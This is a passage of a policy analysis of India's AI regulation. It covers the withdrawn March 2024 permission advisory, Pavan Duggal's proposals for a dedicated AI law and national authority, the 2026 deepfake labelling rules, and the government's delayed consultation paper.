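The most basic objection, which Sinha raised on 6 March, is that the ministry cited no power to demand approval. The ministry might have done better to formally amend the IT Rules to make permission part of an intermediary's due diligence. Even then, a court could have found that the IT Act lets the government set conditions for safe harbour but not create a licensing system for AI, so a legally secure permission requirement would have needed an Act of Parliament.

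The advisory's vague terms made this worse. Sinha notes that "undertested" and "unreliable" are not defined in law and have no settled meaning in the scientific literature, and considers meaningful compliance almost impossible. In *Shreya Singhal* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the IT Act, which made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages, partly because its wording was too vague. The advisory's terms are even harder to defend because they appeared in a letter rather than in a law passed by Parliament.

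The advisory also raises a constitutional difficulty. Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution guarantees citizens freedom of speech, and Article 19(2) allows reasonable restrictions on it, but only by law and on listed grounds such as public order and defamation. In *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala* (1986), the Supreme Court sided with three Jehovah's Witness children whose school had expelled them for not singing the national anthem. The state relied on education department circulars, and the Court held that departmental instructions without statutory force could not restrict a fundamental right. The same reasoning seems to apply to a ministry advisory. Article 19(2) also does not list "bias" as a ground for restricting speech.

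The case would have been complicated. As a foreign company, Google cannot claim a right that belongs to citizens, so an Indian user or developer would have been a better petitioner. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot's answer is anybody's speech, although Indian courts recognise a right to receive information.

The ministry's best reply came from Vaishnaw, who said the advisory did not bind anyone. If so, it restricted no speech, but no company needed permission either. Yet the ministry had told companies that they "must" have permission and should comply immediately. After they complained, it pointed out that this was only advice. According to The Wire, Internet Freedom Foundation lawyer Apar Gupta was among those who directed their questions at the government itself. Chandrasekhar blamed "noise and confusion" created by people who should have known better.

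### Why the ministry gave way

Most accounts attribute the reversal to industry's reaction. AZB & Partners says it was "presumably due to industry concerns", Mondaq describes an immense backlash, especially from start-ups, and JSA points to ambiguities in the first text. These explanations are compatible, since companies were complaining about both the ambiguities and the burden. They are also consistent with the ministry's decision to remove the requirements for permission and a report but leave the rest.

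An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the first text resulted from another agency's influence and was not the ministry's own idea. They interviewed seventeen people, all anonymously, and their paper does not name the agency. The claim is plausible because the ministry generally favoured light regulation while other parts of the government wanted more, and it would also explain why the ministry gave up the requirement so easily. But officials have a motive to disown an advisory that went badly, and the ministry's own junior minister had attacked "unreliable" models the week before it was issued and defended it afterwards. Sinha had already compared the affair to the draft National Encryption Policy of 2015, which the government withdrew within a month and blamed on a junior officer.

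*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024), a brief from a research institute in Singapore, gives a more favorable account, treating the issue and withdrawal of the advisory as a sign of agility. The ministry did correct itself quickly, but a short consultation in February would have brought out the same objections before companies had to decide whether to hold back their products.

### What Duggal's position implies

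Duggal has no known published comment on either March advisory, so his view of them can only be inferred. He wants a statute, and a statute could have supplied the legal power that the permission requirement lacked. That does not show that he wanted the requirement, because Parliament could pass an AI law that required companies to get approval, only required them to disclose their test results, or did neither.

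Duggal's other statements do not show whether he supported the permission requirement. He welcomed the binding cybersecurity directions of 2022, but CERT-In issued those under a section of the IT Act, and the ministry had no comparable legal authority in March 2024. In September 2026 he was calling for strict AI regulation to protect national security and human rights, according to *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty* (Chundawat, 2026), but strict regulation could mean either prior approval or heavy penalties after harm has occurred.

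## What law does Duggal want, and how far has India moved towards one?

Duggal wants Parliament to pass a dedicated AI law, set up a national authority to enforce it and let people harmed by AI claim redress. India has gone part of the way. It has had binding rules on AI-generated images, audio and video since February 2026, and in October the minister responsible said that a law was now needed to address the risks of AI. But by 6 December 2026 the government had published neither a bill nor the consultation paper it had promised.

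### What Duggal proposes

Duggal set out most of his programme in May 2026, in two interviews at CyberComm, a conference in New Delhi organised by the business federation FICCI. In one, reported by a news agency and published in The Tribune as *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate*, he called the IT Act "thoroughly inadequate" for AI and said much the same of India's privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023. He proposed a National AI Accountability Authority to "make all AI algorithms accountable to law" and give remedies to people whom AI harms. He said India should design its own approach, which other countries of the Global South might then follow. In the other interview, with the website The Interview World, he said neither Act gives people harmed by AI a comprehensive way to get redress.

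He had made a longer case in February in *India's AI Legal Crisis* (Outlook India, 2026), which its author's note credits to him. He wants one authority to bring together work now spread across ministries. He asks who should pay when an AI system causes harm and neither its developer, the company using it nor the user is clearly responsible. He also asks whether an AI system can itself have rights or liabilities, and who owns what it produces. These are good questions for a legislator, but he mostly leaves them open. For example, he does not choose there between making developers pay for every harm and requiring victims to prove carelessness.

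Duggal's most concrete demand is data localisation, which means keeping Indians' data on servers in India. He told The Interview World that data stored abroad comes under the control of foreign governments and intelligence agencies. His model is the Reserve Bank of India, which requires Indians' financial data to stay in the country. The privacy law, by contrast, allows transfers to any country the government has not ruled out. Localisation could help police who need records from a foreign company, but it has less to do with liability for AI. Parliament could make a developer liable for what its chatbot tells users in India wherever the servers are, although enforcing a judgment abroad would still be difficult.

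In September 2026 Duggal extended his call for legislation to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as buying goods or sending messages with little supervision. Chundawat reports him saying that no country had yet passed a law specifically on these systems and that Singapore had only voluntary guidelines. He wanted India to pass the first such law and to recognise that humans have rights against AI. He did not say what the law should require.

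In the Outlook article he had called the legal status of AI agents "entirely undefined", including when they enter contracts. That is an overstatement, because Section 11 of the IT Act already treats an electronic message as the sender's own if it came from a system programmed on the sender's behalf to operate automatically. So a person whose agent orders a fridge cannot easily disown the order just because software placed it. But the provision was written for much simpler software, and is not much help if the agent orders forty fridges or breaks into the shop's website to get a discount.

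### From an advisory to a binding rule

Chambers (2026) explains that on 10 February 2026 the ministry used its rule-making power under section 87 of the IT Act to make the labels it had requested in 2024 mandatory. The procedure was more formal than in 2024, when a minister tried to exempt start-ups from an advisory with a post on X. When the ministry found that the new rules cited the code of criminal procedure without the penal code, it published a correction in the Gazette of India.

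The amendments cover "synthetically generated information". According to the ministry's guidance, quoted by Outlook Money (2026), content counts only if someone has used a computer to create or alter it so that it seems real and is likely to be indistinguishable from a real person or event. A fake video of a minister announcing a cash grant would count, but a colour-corrected holiday photo would not, because the rules exclude routine editing that does not distort the meaning. The summary in The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) indicates that the definition is also limited to audio and visual material, whereas the March 2024 advisories covered text as well. Gemini's written answer about Modi would therefore need no label under the 2026 rules.

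Nishith Desai Associates (2026), a law firm, divides synthetic content into what services must prevent and what they may allow with a label. The prohibited kind includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, false documents and deceptive impersonation, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). For the rest, SCC Online (2026) lists these duties:

- a clear label on visual content, or a spoken disclosure before audio;
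- permanent metadata, where technically feasible, such as a unique identifier or the name of the tool that made the content;
- a bar on letting users remove or hide either of them.

The largest platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. The check is probably the hardest part, because fraudsters will not declare their deepfakes and platforms will need detection software that works to catch them.

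Platforms now have three hours to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice, and two hours after a complaint about intimate or morphed images. They have longer for other complaints. A copy of the ministry's guidance, *IT Act & Rules*, shows the limit falling from 72 hours to 36 for most other removal requests, and from 15 days to seven for general grievances.

Three hours is enough time to take down a video, but often not to find out whether it is satire or whether the notice is lawful. A platform that delays may lose its safe harbour. Under the guidance, removing content with automated tools does not forfeit that protection, so a platform can wrongly delete a joke and still be protected. The rules therefore encourage platforms to remove too much. This benefits victims of deepfakes, but everyone else who posts risks having legitimate content removed.

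Roy Chowdhury, a lawyer at JSA, describes active measures against synthetic content as a condition of safe harbour. That condition makes the rules much stronger than the advisories, but also ties them to a law about platforms. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected to the draft for this reason. It wanted a dedicated AI framework, and pointed out that rules made under the IT Act are valid only if they stay within the Act. Duggal raised a related objection in Outlook, that the amendments rest on a system designed for companies that host other people's content rather than companies whose products create it.

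### Does breaking the rules have consequences?

Duggal told The Interview World that the labelling rules were a constructive step but that weak enforcement severely undermined them. He said companies have little incentive to comply without meaningful legal consequences. Yet three months earlier he had written in Outlook that the rules were a genuine step forward and that a company that fails to label synthetic content loses its statutory immunity.

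Losing safe harbour is a legal consequence, but how much it matters depends on the content. Suppose a video site fails to label two AI-generated clips, one showing a waterfall that does not exist and the other showing a well-known banker recommending a fraudulent investment. Nobody can sue over the waterfall, so losing protection for that clip has no effect on the site. People who lost money on the investment might sue, and the site would have to defend itself without section 79, but many of them would give up before a court decided.

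Duggal's claim is too strong for large social networks, where the threat is still serious because they host millions of posts that could lead to legal claims. It is closer to the truth for a small site that nobody is likely to sue, and for an AI developer that may never have had safe harbour to lose. He gave no example of a company that had broken the rules without consequences, and the rules had been in force for only three months when he spoke.

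A better version of Duggal's argument makes a strong case for legislation, at least on penalties. The penalty for a missing label does not fit the breach. These failures are mostly small but common, so a regulator's fine suits them better than a lawsuit by whoever suffers harm. The ministry cannot create a substantial new fine by amending the IT Rules, so Parliament would have to authorise one.

### Minimal regulation and an authority over every algorithm

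It is unclear how much regulation Duggal wants. In the May report, he says that trade bodies favour minimal regulation and are open to regulating themselves, but warns against leaving AI entirely to the market. He then says "Don't come with over-regulation because over-regulation is going to overkill", and calls for minimal regulation and very clear rules. The report does not make clear whether this is his own view or still his account of what industry wants. The quotations are also a little unreliable, since he appears to say that trade bodies want minimal regulation because "regulation of AI means more innovation", which makes sense only with "minimal" before "regulation".

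The Outlook article is better evidence, because he was writing for himself. He calls the fear of stifling innovation reasonable and argues that businesses invest more confidently when they know who is liable, so he probably does believe in clear rules. It is less clear that he wants only a few. He also complains that security, transparency and the auditing of algorithms all cost money, so the companies most likely to cause harm skip them when they are voluntary. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it leads towards compulsory audits, which go beyond minimal regulation.

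His proposed authority raises the same problem. If making "all AI algorithms" accountable means only that companies cannot escape the law by blaming their software, a small authority that heard complaints would be enough. If it means that officials must inspect every algorithm, the authority would have to examine spam filters and film recommendations as well as systems that diagnose cancer. No government could do this well, and start-ups would object to approvals as they did in March 2024. Duggal has not said whether the authority would license products, carry out audits, impose fines or award compensation, so it is not yet clear whether his proposal is "minimal".

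### The case for relying on existing law

People can recognise AI's risks and still oppose a dedicated law. In Trilegal's *Regulation of AI in India* (2025), the lawyer Nikhil Narendran argues that the IT Act and the privacy law already address many of these risks, and that stronger enforcement is needed against harms that generative AI makes worse. A second statute against conduct that is already a crime would not help the police find suspects, and drafting it takes attention away from training investigators. Duggal's own complaint about the February rules is about enforcement. He also calls India's 2013 cybersecurity policy a "paper tiger" because nobody implemented it, and the same could happen to an AI Act.

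Khushbu Jain, who also practises before the Supreme Court, warns in *India's AI Moment* (2026) that rigid rules introduced too early could drive ambitious founders and researchers to more permissive countries. Jain notes that data protection, consumer, election and sector-specific rules already apply to AI, and opposes a single law covering everything "from chip design to poetry bots". Neither Jain nor Duggal gives figures for the effect of regulation on investment. The protests of March 2024 partly support both of them, since start-ups objected to the vagueness of the permission requirement as well as its cost.

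But these critics are also open to changing the law. Narendran suggests considering a new safe harbour for generative AI, based on a duty of care for developers. Jain wants legal duties to keep records of important automated decisions, provide for human oversight and assess risks before launch. Those duties would need legislation. The critics therefore disagree with Duggal less about whether to legislate than about how much to put in one Act and whether to create a new authority.

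Existing law looks weakest where the government uses AI. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a welfare system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. Thousands of families lost benefits through the same system, and according to Pattanaik no law required an official to explain the decision or recheck it. Labelling deepfakes does not address this kind of harm. On 13 August 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a request for guidelines on AI use by governments and asked the central government to consider the matter, as Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*. Duggal's phrase "all AI algorithms" would cover the welfare system, although his examples mostly concern companies and foreign powers.

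### From guidelines to a promised law

The government spent two years preparing an approach that did not need an act of Parliament. On 9 November 2023, two days after the first deepfake advisory, the ministry set up a subcommittee on AI governance with six weeks to produce a first draft, according to papers reproduced by the Delhi High Court. The ministry published the resulting India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. They contain seven principles and recommendations in six areas. Companies have no legal duty to follow them. On 19 December the government told the upper house of Parliament that a single law across all sectors was not needed at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

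The guidelines left room for legislation. They recommended reviewing existing laws for gaps, including on liability and copyright, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). They also proposed an AI Governance Group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute. These bodies could coordinate ministries, which is part of what Duggal wants, but guidelines cannot give them the power to punish companies or compensate victims.

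By June 2026 Vaishnaw was saying that the IT Act predated the rapid rise of AI and that India might need a new legal framework. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said, "Probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation," but gave no date. In Kumar (2026), *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, he says that new rules under existing laws had adequately dealt with the first concerns about AI, but that the ministry now felt it might need to do more. Duggal, by contrast, thinks the IT Act was never adequate for AI.

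Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month. He said it would form the basis for regulation and cover safety, skills and inclusion, among other things. But he also called for a "techno-legal approach" that combines rules with technical tools, saying that AI "cannot be regulated by just having a law" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). He expected industry to take the main responsibility for tackling the risks. Duggal, who says Indians tend to act only when the law compels them, would presumably want more than that. Press accounts of the minister's plans mentioned neither a national authority nor compensation for victims.

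On 23 October Vaishnaw said that the risks had crossed a threshold that called for legislation, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He did not explain what had changed since December. There is no evidence that Duggal persuaded him. Duggal had been asking for a law since 2023, but the government preferred guidelines for two years, and Krishnan attributed the rethink to new threats.

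The consultation paper did not appear on time. On 6 December the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). This is a reasonable excuse for a few weeks' delay, but models will still be changing when the ministry finishes its draft, and a bill would then have to pass Parliament.
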